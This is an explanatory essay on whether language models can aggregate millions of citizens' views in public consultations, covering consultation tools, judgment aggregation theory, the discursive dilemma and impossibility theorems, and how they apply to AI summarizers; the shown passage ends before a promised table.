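# Can a language model aggregate millions of citizens' views without incoherence or hidden agenda-setting?

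## What does it mean to aggregate citizens' views, and where do language models do it?

Aggregating citizens' views means combining many people's opinions into one result that represents them all, such as a decision, a ranking of options, a list of positions or a written summary. Elections and referendums do this by counting votes. In a public consultation, a government publishes a plan, people reply in their own words, and officials read the replies and report what the public thinks. In recent years, governments, researchers and civic groups have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this reading and reporting.

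Aggregation is narrower than deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to support deliberation and warn against settling for "mere preference aggregation". They criticize existing methods mostly for their scale. A citizens' assembly, where ordinary people meet to study and discuss an issue, typically has 50 to 200 members, while an open comment period is open to everyone but produces little real exchange. Still, a deliberation that ends in a shared document requires aggregating views at some point, and a language model can do that too.

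Two things can go wrong when a language model aggregates citizens' views. The text it produces may commit the public to statements that cannot all be true, and whoever chooses the question, categories or wording may determine the outcome without anyone noticing.

### Counting, ranking and judging

Suppose a city is considering a road charge, a fee for driving into the centre. The simplest approach is to ask every resident for a yes or a no and count the answers. With only two possible answers, the case for majority voting is unusually strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. Majority rule is the only method that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both answers alike, and responds to changed votes in the right direction (if the count is tied and one person switches to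 yes, yes wins). Any other method gives up at least one of these features. Requiring a two-thirds majority for the charge, for instance, doesn't treat both answers alike, because it favours leaving things as they are.

Ranking is harder. Let the city offer the charge, more buses, or no change, and take 100 residents:

- 40 put the charge first, buses second and no change last.
- 35 put no change first, buses second and the charge last.
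- 25 put buses first, no change second and the charge last.

If the city counts first choices, the charge wins with 40. If it compares the options in pairs, buses win, beating the charge by 60 to 40 and no change by 65 to 35. The residents' opinions are the same in both counts and only the method differs, so the choice of method needs its own justification.

Residents also have reasons, and reasons bring in a further kind of problem. The city might put three statements to them:

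- The charge would reduce traffic in the centre.
- The charge would be fair to people on low incomes.
- The city should introduce the charge.

Suppose everyone agrees that the city should introduce the charge if and only if it would both reduce traffic and be fair. The answers are now logically linked, so a resident who thinks the charge effective and fair but still opposes it contradicts herself. Linked questions like these are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions a hiring committee that weighs a candidate's teaching and research, and a city council whose members must say whether they want a bridge and why.

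Such bundles are the subject of judgment aggregation theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics, law, political science and computer science. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) defines its basic terms. A proposition is a statement that a person can accept or reject. The agenda is the set of propositions the group judges, each together with its negation. The road-charge agenda therefore has six members, the three statements above and their negations. The statements about traffic and fairness are premises, which people give as reasons, and the statement about introducing the charge is the conclusion, which the premises settle.

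A judgment set contains all the propositions on the agenda that a person or the group accepts. It is consistent if all its propositions can be true together, and complete if it includes every proposition on the agenda or its negation. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, but only four are consistent here, because a resident's answers on traffic and fairness determine the answer on the charge.

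An aggregation rule turns everyone's judgment sets into one collective judgment set. Taking a majority vote on each proposition is one such rule. Requiring two thirds on each is another, and so is copying the judgment set of one fixed person, which theorists call a dictatorship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a rule by its inputs and outputs, so two different procedures that always give the same results are the same rule. Even with three voters and a single yes-or-no question, there are eight combinations of votes, and if each combination may lead to yes, no or a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Because there are so many, theorists seldom inspect rules one at a time. Instead, they state conditions that a good rule should meet and ask which rules, if any, meet them all.

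List points out that majority voting carries no risk of inconsistency on a single question, or on several questions with no logical links between them. When the propositions are logically connected, majority judgments can be inconsistent, and a family of impossibility theorems shows that no rule can have every feature one would want.

The theory takes the agenda and each person's judgments as given. A consultation that collects free text has neither, so a person or a program must turn what people write into propositions before anyone can apply an aggregation rule.

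### From a question to a report

Most systems that use language models to aggregate citizens' views go through roughly the same stages. A resident might send the city this comment: "I'd pay the charge if the night buses actually ran, but my sister cleans offices at five in the morning and she'd be hit worst."

1. Posing the question. The organizers decide what is open for discussion and in what words. "Should we have a road charge?" invites opposition, while "How should we design the road charge?" leaves an opponent with nowhere obvious to put it. Milder wordings do some of this as well. The AI Objectives Institute, the organization behind a tool called Talk to the City, gives as a sample question for members of a labor union "What should be our top priorities for improving workplace conditions?" A member who thinks that the union should be putting its effort into something other than workplace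 conditions has to answer a question that nobody asked.

2. Collecting free text. The organizers decide who hears about the exercise, through which channels people can reply, and in which languages. In 2019 the Swiss city of Lugano let residents speak their views on self-driving vehicles aloud, and software transcribed and analysed around 2,500 statements, a case that appears in the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. People who would never fill in a web form may well talk into a microphone, so the channel affects whose views are in the pile.

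3. Extracting claims. A language model breaks each comment into short separate statements, which Talk to the City's *tttc-turbo documentation* calls atomic "claims". The decision here is what the person actually asserted. The comment above might yield "The charge is acceptable if night buses run" and "The charge hits early-morning workers hardest". It might also yield a flat "Supports the charge", and then her condition is gone. The model makes this decision under a prompt, a written instruction that a developer or the organizer supplies, so they share in it.

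4. Grouping. Software sorts the claims into themes. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the British science and technology department's public record of a tool with that name, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Somebody or something has to decide which claims count as the same and how many themes there should be. In ThemeFinder, the open-source engine inside Consult, one prompt generates themes, another merges those that overlap, and a further one standardizes their descriptions. The cleaner's early shift could end up under "fairness to shift workers", or it could disappear into "cost".

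5. Selecting or writing statements. Some systems pick sentences that participants wrote, and others compose new ones. The decision is which statements will stand for the group. "Residents support the charge if public transport improves" and "Residents disagree about whether the charge is fair" could both be accurate accounts of the same pile of comments, and a council that read only one of them might well vote differently from a council that read only the other.

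6. Reporting. An official or a model decides what comes first, whether to give numbers or words such as "many", how much room a small minority gets, and whether readers can trace a sentence back to the comments behind it.

Theorists use "agenda setter" to mean whoever decides which propositions a group considers, in what words and in what order. That person is usually easy to identify in a parliament, but in the chain above the role is shared by the official who wrote the question, the developer who wrote the prompts, the model that applied them and the analyst who edited the list of themes. Quite possibly, none of these people thinks of their work as setting an agenda.

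### Three kinds of tool

Some tools, such as the open-source platform Polis, let people submit short statements and vote to agree or disagree with other people's. Polis uses those votes to find clusters of opinion.

Other systems write on the group's behalf. Some, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, produce a consensus statement, a single text meant to be acceptable to as many members as possible. Others produce a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the group's different views.

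A summarizer turns many free-text contributions into a short report, using either a language model alone or a chain of steps that includes one. Examples are Talk to the City and Consult, which the British government's AI incubator built for public consultations.

The boundaries are loose. Talk to the City, for example, accepts survey data from Polis as input. The AI Objectives Institute lists "secure and validated preference aggregation", such as voting with identity checks, among the uses the tool is not meant for. That limit is sensible, but a busy reader may still mistake a report that sorts a population's views into topics for the result of a vote.

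### How common the practice is, and how large

Evidence on how far this has spread comes mainly from a 2026 study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The study covers 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts them into nine types of application. The three most widespread are translation, virtual assistants such as chatbots, and "sense-making", the study's name for software that analyses large amounts of text from citizens. Local governments are ahead of national ones. Most adoption is ad hoc or in pilot projects, although a growing number of national governments are working on coordinated strategies or tools.

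The study gives a good idea of the range of uses but little idea of how common they are. Its researchers found the cases through desk research, and the OECD calls the findings "not generalisable" to AI in citizen participation as a whole. Not all 50 cases involve aggregation. For example, Bogotá's chatbot Chatico helps residents navigate a participation platform, and a Brazilian avatar translates web pages into sign language. A separate study for the European Parliament, which DLR Projektträger's *Digital tools and AI for greater citizen participation in EU politic* (2026) announced in March, analysed 94 digital participation tools. That number suggests a crowded market, but it doesn't show how many governments rely on the tools.

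Governments are interested because language models could save analysts' time. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and according to the OECD, one that draws 30,000 responses takes a team of 25 analysts three months. At that pace, the same team would need more than eight years to analyse a million responses. In 2024, Cambridge used a sense-making tool to analyse residents' comments about a neighbourhood design code. The council's consultation team estimated, without a controlled comparison, that the tool saved about half the time such analysis takes.

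Most of the documented exercises involved far fewer than a million people. The table lists some of the larger ones. The figures come from the OECD, except the one for Fort Collins, Colorado, which comes from *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026).

| Exercise | Size of the input | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Débat, France, 2019 | 1.9 million online submissions | Analysed and clustered the text |
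| "What do you think, Finland?", 2024 | Over 18,000 participants | Mapped votes on statements (Polis) |
| Citizens' Climate Assembly, Austria, 2022 | About 6,000 participants in the online discussion | Mapped opinions on draft recommendations (Polis) |
| Land-use dispute, Fort Collins | Over 4,000 long responses | Helped the city analyse the text |

The only entry in the table that reaches the millions, France's national consultation after the Yellow Vest protests, predates today's language models. In Finland and Austria, the software worked mainly from people's votes on short statements, which is much easier than reading free prose. The OECD describes the Habermas Machine's 5,734 British participants as a virtual assembly, but they worked in small groups, so no single statement had to represent all of them. Fort Collins comes closest to a recent case of software reading what thousands of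 people wrote at length, and it would have to be about 250 times larger to reach a million.

The government of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, has collected millions of responses from residents it asked for ideas about the state's development up to 2047. The campaign had drawn more than 5.7 million by 27 October 2025, according to IANS's *UP's 'Viksit 2047' campaign becomes mass movement with 57 lakh inputs* (a lakh is 100,000), and Oneindia later put the number of suggestions above 9.8 million. The chief minister told officials to analyse them, so the campaign is good evidence of how many responses citizens will send in, but not of how well a language model can process them.

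Cost will probably not keep the practice at its present size for long. Once a system exists, the expense of processing another comment is computing time rather than an analyst's labor, and Enríquez and colleagues report that the price of running a model at a given level of quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

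## Why can consistent citizens add up to an inconsistent public?

Lawyers came across this problem first. Suppose that three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give the judges these views:

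| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly. If the court votes on the case as a whole, the defendant wins by two to one. If it votes on the two issues and then applies the law to the results, it finds both a contract and a breach, and the defendant loses. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox. They say both methods usually lead to the same verdict, so a court can go a long time without noticing that it has a choice. For cases where the methods lead to different verdicts, *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) suggested that the judges take a "metavote" on which method to use. The puzzle is older than their work, and List mentions a similar example from 1921.

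The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the same problem can arise without a court or a law. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit 2001) describes employees who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious and the protection would work. As with the judges, a majority can accept each reason while a majority rejects the sacrifice. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma because the group must either follow the vote on the sacrifice and contradict the reasons it has endorsed, or follow the votes on the reasons and make a sacrifice that most of its members reject.

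Whatever the size of the group, the dilemma arises when each premise has majority support but only a minority accepts both. It can also arise when one reason is enough to justify the conclusion. Pettit's employees might agree to install a time clock if it would either raise productivity or reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share. A majority can then reject each reason even though most employees accept at least one and therefore want the clock.

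With three premises, the result can be more extreme. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) add the question of whether the employees can bear the loss of pay. In their example, two out of three employees accept each premise, but no employee accepts all three, so everyone opposes the sacrifice. A group that voted on the premises would adopt a measure that none of its members wants. The votes can also take place months apart. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When the members have to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, their earlier votes limit what they can consistently say. A government that consults the public every few months could face the same problem.

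### A million citizens and a road charge

The following example is constructed, with invented numbers. A city asks one million citizens to judge three propositions:

- *p*: Congestion is serious.
- *q*: A road charge would reduce it.
- *r*: The city should introduce the charge.

Everyone agrees that *r* holds exactly when *p* and *q* both hold. The citizens answer as follows:

| Citizens | *p* | *q* | *r* |
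|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 360,000 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 340,000 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Share accepting | 66% | 64% | 30% |

The 360,000 think that traffic is bad but that a charge wouldn't reduce it. The 340,000 think that a charge would reduce traffic but that there isn't enough of it to worry about. Both groups have a sensible reason to oppose the charge, and no citizen holds contradictory views. Yet 66% accept *p*, 64% accept *q* and 70% reject *r*. Since everyone also accepts the rule that links the three propositions, combining the majority views produces a contradiction. The margins are large, so a recount or a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

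Support for the conclusion can vary widely even when the totals for the premises are fixed. If 66% of citizens accept *p* and 64% accept *q*, then between 30% and 64% accept both. In the constructed example, the share is 30%, the lowest possible. If 640,000 citizens instead accepted all three propositions, 20,000 accepted only *p* and 340,000 accepted none, the totals for *p* and *q* would be the same, but 64% would want the charge. Someone who sees only the premise totals therefore can't tell whether most citizens want the charge or oppose it by more than two to one.

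It is consistent to report that 66% of citizens accept *p*, 64% accept *q* and 70% reject *r*, since these are three true statements about how many people hold each view. The contradiction appears when a report attributes all three views to a single body, as in "The public believes that congestion is serious and that a charge would reduce it, but it doesn't want the charge."

A city official might reply that the city only needs to know whether people want the charge, not why. For some questions that is right. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food. Patricia thinks the bistro's is better, and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted on their reasons, one majority would choose to go by the food and another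 would judge the ribs better, so they would eat ribs. But two of the three want the bistro, and Kornhauser and Sager see no reason to send them anywhere else.

The friends are expressing preferences, which Kornhauser and Sager (1986) had distinguished from judgments in an earlier article, *Unpacking the Court*. They point out that one person's preference for meat doesn't conflict with another's preference for fish. But the judgments "meat is the healthier food" and "fish is the healthier food" do conflict, and people who disagree about them have a reason to reconsider. In the road-charge example, *p* and *q* are judgments of this kind. A city can ignore them if it only counts answers to *r*. But if it commissions a report on what its citizens think about traffic, charges and what to do next, it is asking for all three, and it will probably want them to be consistent.

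### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved that no rule that shares a few features of majority voting can guarantee a consistent result. As Mongin explains in *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), lawyers had worried that two methods could give different verdicts, whereas the new theory looks for contradictions in the whole set of accepted propositions, regardless of which ones are called premises.

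The theorem covers any group of two or more people. The agenda must contain at least two separate basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". In the road-charge example, *r* plays the part of "P and Q", because everyone agrees that the two stand or fall together. List and Pettit place three conditions on the aggregation rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgment sets, provided that each person's set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
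- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people exchange judgment sets with one another.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on which individuals accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

A judgment set is deductively closed if it includes everything on the agenda that follows from its other members. If *p* and *q* together imply *r*, someone who accepts *p* and *q* also accepts *r*. List and Pettit use "consistent" narrowly to mean that a set never contains both a proposition and its negation. Together with deductive closure, this guarantees consistency in the ordinary sense.

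The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and always produces a collective judgment set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed. The idea of the proof is to find a pattern of answers in which *p*, *q* and the negation of *r* all have equally many supporters. It takes five steps, shown here for a million citizens:

1. By systematicity, all that counts for a proposition is who accepts it. By anonymity, it can't matter who they are, only how many. So if two propositions have the same number of supporters, the public must accept both or neither.
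2. By universal domain, the rule has to handle any pattern of answers. Suppose that 400,000 citizens accept *p*, *q* and *r*, 200,000 accept only *p*, 200,000 accept only *q*, and 200,000 reject all three.
3. Now *p* has 600,000 supporters, *q* has 600,000, and the negation of *r* has 600,000. By step 1, the public accepts all three of these or none of them.
4. If it accepts all three, then it accepts *p* and *q*, and deductive closure commits it to *r* as well. It accepts both *r* and the negation of *r*, which is inconsistent.
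5. If it accepts none of them, completeness commits it to the negation of *p*, the negation of *q*, and *r*. But *p* follows from *r*, so it accepts both *p* and the negation of *p*, which is inconsistent too.

These steps apply equally to majority rule, to a rule that requires two thirds or unanimity, and even to a perverse rule under which the public accepts whatever a minority believes. The problem can also arise without ties. List and Pettit's proof covers groups of every size and uses a tie between *r* and its negation only when the number of members is even. They point out that the theorem also holds for odd numbers, where no tie can occur, and the pattern in step 2 shows that a group of a million can face the same problem without a tie.

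For each rule, the proof needs only one pattern of answers on which the rule fails. It doesn't show how often real citizens produce such patterns, and a city could run many consultations without meeting one. The proof also assumes that every citizen is perfectly rational, while real people contradict themselves or have no opinion on many issues. List and Pettit reply that dropping this assumption doesn't help, because a rule that fails on consistent and complete views will still fail if it must also handle inconsistent or incomplete ones.

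### From equal treatment to dictatorship

Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit themselves call it "undeniably a demanding condition". A city might reasonably want to use one rule to decide whether traffic is bad and another to decide whether to charge drivers. Later theorists therefore kept only the half of systematicity called independence, which requires the collective judgment on a proposition to depend only on individuals' judgments on that proposition. This allows different propositions to have different thresholds. These theorists also added respect for unanimity, which requires the group to accept any proposition that everyone accepts, and replaced anonymity with the weaker requirement that the rule not be a dictatorship.

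These demands are mild and can be met on some agendas, but the impossibility returns when the agenda has enough logical connections. One proposition conditionally entails another if the second follows from the first together with other propositions on the agenda, and those other propositions are consistent with the first and, separately, with the negation of the second. For instance, *p* conditionally entails *r* with the help of *q*. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of such steps leads from every proposition to every other.

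Nehring and Puppe proved the first result of this type in 2002. They showed that, on a path-connected agenda, only dictatorships satisfy universal domain, independence and respect for unanimity, always give a complete and consistent result, and never turn acceptance into rejection when a proposition gains a supporter. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, and, independently, Dokow and Holzman removed the last of these requirements. Instead, they required the agenda to also contain a contradictory set of propositions that becomes consistent if any single member is dropped, and also if some even number of members are negated. Dokow and Holzman also showed that, for three or more people, if an agenda lacks either of these two properties, some rule that isn't a dictatorship meets the remaining requirements.

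The proof that such mild conditions lead to a dictator, which List sets out in his review, uses winning coalitions. A set of people is a winning coalition for a proposition if the public accepts the proposition whenever exactly those people do. On a path-connected agenda, the chains of entailment force every proposition to have the same winning coalitions. The remaining conditions therefore imply systematicity, even though the theorists had dropped it as an assumption.

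Suppose that in the road-charge example, the 660,000 citizens who accept *p* are a winning coalition and the 640,000 who accept *q* are another. The public then accepts *p* and *q*, and it accepts the linking rule because everyone does, so it must also accept *r*. Only 300,000 people accept *r*, so they must be a winning coalition too, for every proposition on the agenda and not just for *r*. In general, the overlap of any two winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition. Repeatedly taking overlaps leaves smaller coalitions, but never an empty one, because if nobody accepts a proposition then everyone accepts its negation, and the public must accept the negation too. The process ends with one citizen whose judgments are always the public's.

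Mongin's analysis of the contract case suggests that whether this theorem applies to the road charge depends on the rule linking premises and conclusion. Suppose first that all citizens take that rule for granted and the city doesn't ask about it. The agenda is then not path-connected. From "congestion is not serious" one can get to "don't introduce the charge", and from there, with *p* as a helper, to "a charge would not reduce it", but no chain leads back to any of the three affirmative propositions. So there is an aggregation rule that isn't a dictatorship. Under it, the public accepts *p*, *q* or *r* only if all million citizens accept it, and otherwise accepts the negation. This is consistent, because everyone accepts *r* exactly when everyone accepts both *p* and *q*. It also treats all citizens alike and decides each proposition separately. But it is a terrible rule, because one person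 who thinks the traffic is fine would commit the public to that view against the other 999,999. Lowering the threshold for either premise by even one person would make inconsistency possible again.

If the linking rule is on the agenda, so that citizens can reject it, the agenda is path-connected and the dictatorship theorem applies. Real consultations are probably closer to this case. For example, the resident who would pay the charge if the night buses ran, and who worries about her sister's early shift, doesn't think congestion and effectiveness settle the matter. List and Pettit's original theorem applies whether or not the linking rule is on the agenda, because systematicity rules out treating a proposition and its negation differently.

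The same theorem also yields the best-known result in the theory of voting. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy four conditions. It must accept every combination of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and have no dictator. The simplest illustration of the difficulty needs three people:

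- The first prefers the charge to buses, and buses to no change.
- The second prefers buses to no change, and no change to the charge.
- The third prefers no change to the charge, and the charge to buses.

Two of them prefer the charge to buses, two prefer buses to no change, and two prefer no change to the charge, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Dietrich and List treat each comparison, such as "the charge is better than buses", as a proposition. A ranking is then a set of judgments, and a circular ranking is an inconsistent set. They show that these comparisons are connected in all the ways the dictatorship theorem requires, and Arrow's conditions become the conditions of that theorem. Arrow's result follows, at least for rankings without ties. List and Pettit's earlier *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) had derived only a weaker, related result. It also found no obvious way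 to rewrite judgments as preferences, which suggests that judgment aggregation is the more general problem. Mongin adds that deriving Arrow's full theorem, which allows ties, from judgment aggregation takes a roundabout argument.

### Questions with more than two answers

All of this concerns propositions that people accept or reject, but many public questions have numerical answers, such as how high a charge should be or how much money it would raise. Averaging people's answers can also produce an inconsistent result, as Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

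| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians don't, since 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion, not 2,900 billion. The averages don't either, since 103,000 times 30 million is 3,090 billion. A city could have the same problem if it asked residents how many drivers would pay a charge, how much each would pay and how much the charge would raise.

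The paper's first theorem shows that better arithmetic can't solve this. It applies whenever some set of three or more answers is contradictory although every smaller part of it is consistent. Accepting *p*, accepting *q* and rejecting *r* is such a set, so the road charge qualifies even when nobody disputes the linking rule. For problems like these, no aggregation rule satisfies all six of the following conditions:

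- Universality: the rule works for every combination of consistent individual answers.
- Collective rationality: the collective answers are consistent.
- Anonymity: the rule treats all individuals alike.
- Pairwise neutrality: if the group splits into two camps, each united behind one full set of answers, and one camp wins, it would also win if the camps swapped answers.
- Issuewise independence: the collective answer to a question depends only on individuals' answers to that question.
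- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a person switches to the group's answers, the group's answers don't change.

Pairwise neutrality excludes the unanimity rule for the road charge because that rule lets a single opponent of the charge override everyone else but never lets a single supporter do so. Averaging violates both the second condition and the last. If half the group answers 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15, and if someone who answered 10 changes to 15, the average rises. The median violates only consistency.

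Dietrich and List find the first four conditions hard to give up and the last two more debatable. It isn't obvious, for instance, why a collective estimate of GDP should ignore what people think about employment. Their reason for keeping both is a second theorem, in which they prove that any rule that accepts all consistent inputs but lacks either condition will sometimes let a person pull a collective answer towards their own by misreporting what they think. Which condition a group should sacrifice therefore depends on what it would lose by dropping each one, and the theorems don't settle that.

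Having more citizens could make the majority judgments consistent if each citizen is more likely than not to be right about every proposition and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority on each proposition becomes almost certain to be right. The truth is consistent, so the majorities would be too, and a million such citizens would practically never answer as they do in the constructed example. Dietrich and List prove a version of this for medians but call its assumptions "very unrealistic". People read the same news, talk to one another and can all be misled by the same evidence, and adding more people doesn't remove an error they share. On a proposition like *r*, people may also agree to disagree about what ought to be done, as List and Puppe (2007) observe in *Judgment aggregation*, and then pooling their information won't bring them together.

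## Do the theorems bind a language model that summarizes millions of people?

An aggregation rule is defined only by its inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require anyone to count ballots. Dietrich and List apply the term even to animal groups, whose members in effect vote on where to go by setting off. A summarizer also seems to fit, since it turns citizens' contributions into a text. But the theorems concern propositions that people accept or reject, and prose rarely takes that form, so someone has to translate both the contributions and the summary into judgments on propositions.

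### A summary as an aggregation rule

In the constructed city, *r* (introduce the charge) holds exactly when *p* (congestion is serious) and *q* (a charge would reduce it) both hold. An analyst could note which of these three propositions each commenter accepts, and then which of them a reasonable reader of the finished summary would attribute to the public.

One complication is that two people with the same judgments may write very different comments, and a model may respond to the more eloquent one. To set this aside, suppose that everyone with the same judgment set sends in the same comment, word for word. There are then only four different comments, in varying numbers. A summarizer that works for every pile of comments must also work for these simple piles, and on them it is an ordinary aggregation rule. Each condition now has a meaning for prose:

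- Universal domain: the summarizer produces a usable text for every pile of consistent comments. Software that filters out some views beforehand doesn't.
- Anonymity: if citizens swapped comments, the text would attribute the same judgments to the public. This fails if the model responds to names, or to where in the pile a comment comes.
- Independence: what the text attributes to the public about the charge depends only on what people think of the charge, and not on what they think of congestion. Systematicity adds that the same pattern of support has the same effect for every proposition.
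- Completeness: a reader can tell, for each proposition, whether the public accepts or rejects it.
- Consistency and deductive closure: a reader can believe everything in the text at once, and the text also accepts whatever follows from it on the agenda.

Independence is the condition that a language model is most likely to break, and breaking it can be useful. When a model processes whole comments, its input shows that people who complain about traffic often think a charge is useless, and this can affect what it writes about the charge. A pipeline that splits comments into separate claims and then counts the claims under each theme is much closer to independence, because the counts don't show which claims came from the same person. In the constructed city, if the last step turned each majority into a sentence about "the public", the summary would be inconsistent.

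So the theorem applies, and it implies that a summarizer whose texts are always complete, consistent and deductively closed must violate universal domain, anonymity or systematicity. A more capable model may do this in a more sensible way, but it can't avoid violating at least one of them. The theorem doesn't predict that any particular summary will contradict itself.

### Percentages instead of a single voice

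A careful summarizer might report only percentages, which can't contradict one another if they are accurate. The theorem doesn't apply to a statement like "66% of residents accept *p*", because the agenda contains only *p*, *q*, *r* and their negations. Percentages are enough for a city that only wants to know how opinion is distributed.

One obstacle to stopping there is that a full account of who accepts what quickly gets too long. With two premises, it has four groups. With ten it has 1,024, and with twenty it has 1,048,576, more than the city has citizens. Any summary short enough to read must leave out most of these combinations, and totals for single propositions can't replace them.

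Ordinary prose also makes it easy to shift from counting people to speaking for them. "Most residents think congestion is serious" is a count. "Residents think congestion is serious" could be a count or a collective view, and "the city wants action on congestion" attributes a view to a single body. Each version is slightly shorter than the one before, so a one-page limit can encourage the shift, whether a person or a model writes the summary.

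The council reading the summary must decide whether to introduce the charge, and it will probably have to give reasons. List and Pettit argue that groups which answer to their own members or to outsiders will want to justify their decisions by general principles, and so will want their judgments to be consistent. Suppose the councillors see 66% for *p* and 64% for *q*, and conclude that the public's own reasoning supports a charge. They have then aggregated the views themselves, using the software's totals, and the theorem applies to the summarizer and the council taken together. Reporting percentages therefore leaves the problem to the reader, which may well be appropriate if the reader is an elected councillor, provided the report includes the 30% who accept *r*.

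### Randomness and vagueness

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, contrast language models with conventional voting methods, which anyone can inspect and run again. When a model writes a consensus statement, they say, "there is no explicit and deterministic aggregation algorithm being applied", and a different random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices) would probably give quite different results. They worry that people on the losing side will have no good reason to accept the outcome. Their point also suggests an objection to using the theorem here, because a theorem about rules seems irrelevant if the model follows no rule.

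The theorem applies even if nobody can write the aggregation rule down. If the model, the prompt, the seed and everything else that affects the output are fixed, the same comments always produce the same text, so each seed defines an aggregation rule, however complicated. If the texts are always complete, consistent and deductively closed, each of these rules violates at least one of the theorem's other conditions. The rules for different seeds may violate different ones.

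Randomness can still help, as a simple lottery shows. Suppose that software picks one of the million citizens at random and publishes her judgments as the public's. The result is always consistent, because every citizen is. In the constructed city, there is a 30% chance that the chosen citizen accepts all three propositions, a 36% chance that she accepts only *p*, and a 34% chance that she accepts only *q*. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, and the chance that the public accepts a proposition equals the share of citizens who accept it. The lottery's odds therefore treat all people and all propositions alike, but one unknown resident dictates the text that the city actually publishes. A language model that gives different answers on different runs isn't even a fair lottery, since nobody has set the odds.

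Opacity mainly hides which condition has failed. A reader can check a single summary for contradictions and gaps, but not for anonymity or independence, because those depend on what the summarizer would have written if the comments had been different. A resident can work that out on paper from a published counting rule, but with a model, somebody has to change the comments and run it again, many times if the output varies.

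A vague summary can also avoid contradiction, but only by giving up the theorem's completeness condition. The sentence "Residents recognize the challenge of congestion and hold a range of views on charging" can't contradict anything about *r*, because it neither accepts nor rejects *r*. That is fine if the text makes clear that it leaves the question unsettled. Otherwise, a councillor who favours the charge can find mild support in the wording while her opponent finds mild resistance, and neither notices that they are filling the gap themselves. Lazar and Manuali similarly suspect that statements models write to attract broad approval may simply be "vague enough to obscure disagreement".

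Hedging a claim doesn't necessarily exempt it from the theorems. "A charge might reduce congestion" is a definite proposition about what is possible, and a person can accept or reject it like any other. List and Pettit treat judgments of probability the same way, as judgments a person either makes or doesn't. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) proves that an impossibility like Arrow's also arises for modal judgments, such as those about possibility and necessity. The proof uses an artificial agenda, built by repeatedly applying one modal operator to one proposition, and residents don't write to the council in such terms. But it does show that adding "might" to every claim isn't enough to avoid the problem.

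### Does a larger public help?

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) derives the conditions under which contradictions average out over a million citizens, as people who are used to surveys may expect them to. In its model, each person independently holds one of the four consistent judgment sets, with the same probabilities for everyone. Let *a* be the probability that a person accepts both premises, *p* and *q*, *b* the probability that they accept only *p*, and *c* the probability that they accept only *q*.

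The contradiction requires majorities for *p* and *q* and a majority against *r*. By the law of large numbers, the actual shares in a group get closer to the underlying probabilities as the group grows. List's result follows:

- If *a* + *b* > ½, *a* + *c* > ½ and *a* < ½, the probability of an inconsistent result approaches 1.
- If at least one of these inequalities is strictly reversed, it approaches 0.

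The constructed city has *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.36 and *c* = 0.34, so all three inequalities hold. If a million people form their views at random with these probabilities, on average 640,000 accept *q*. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(1,000,000 × 0.64 × 0.36) = 480 people. The majority for *q* would disappear only if support fell 140,000 below the average, which is more than 290 standard deviations. The majorities for *p* and against *r* are even less likely to disappear.

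The table gives some of List's calculations for smaller groups, rounded.

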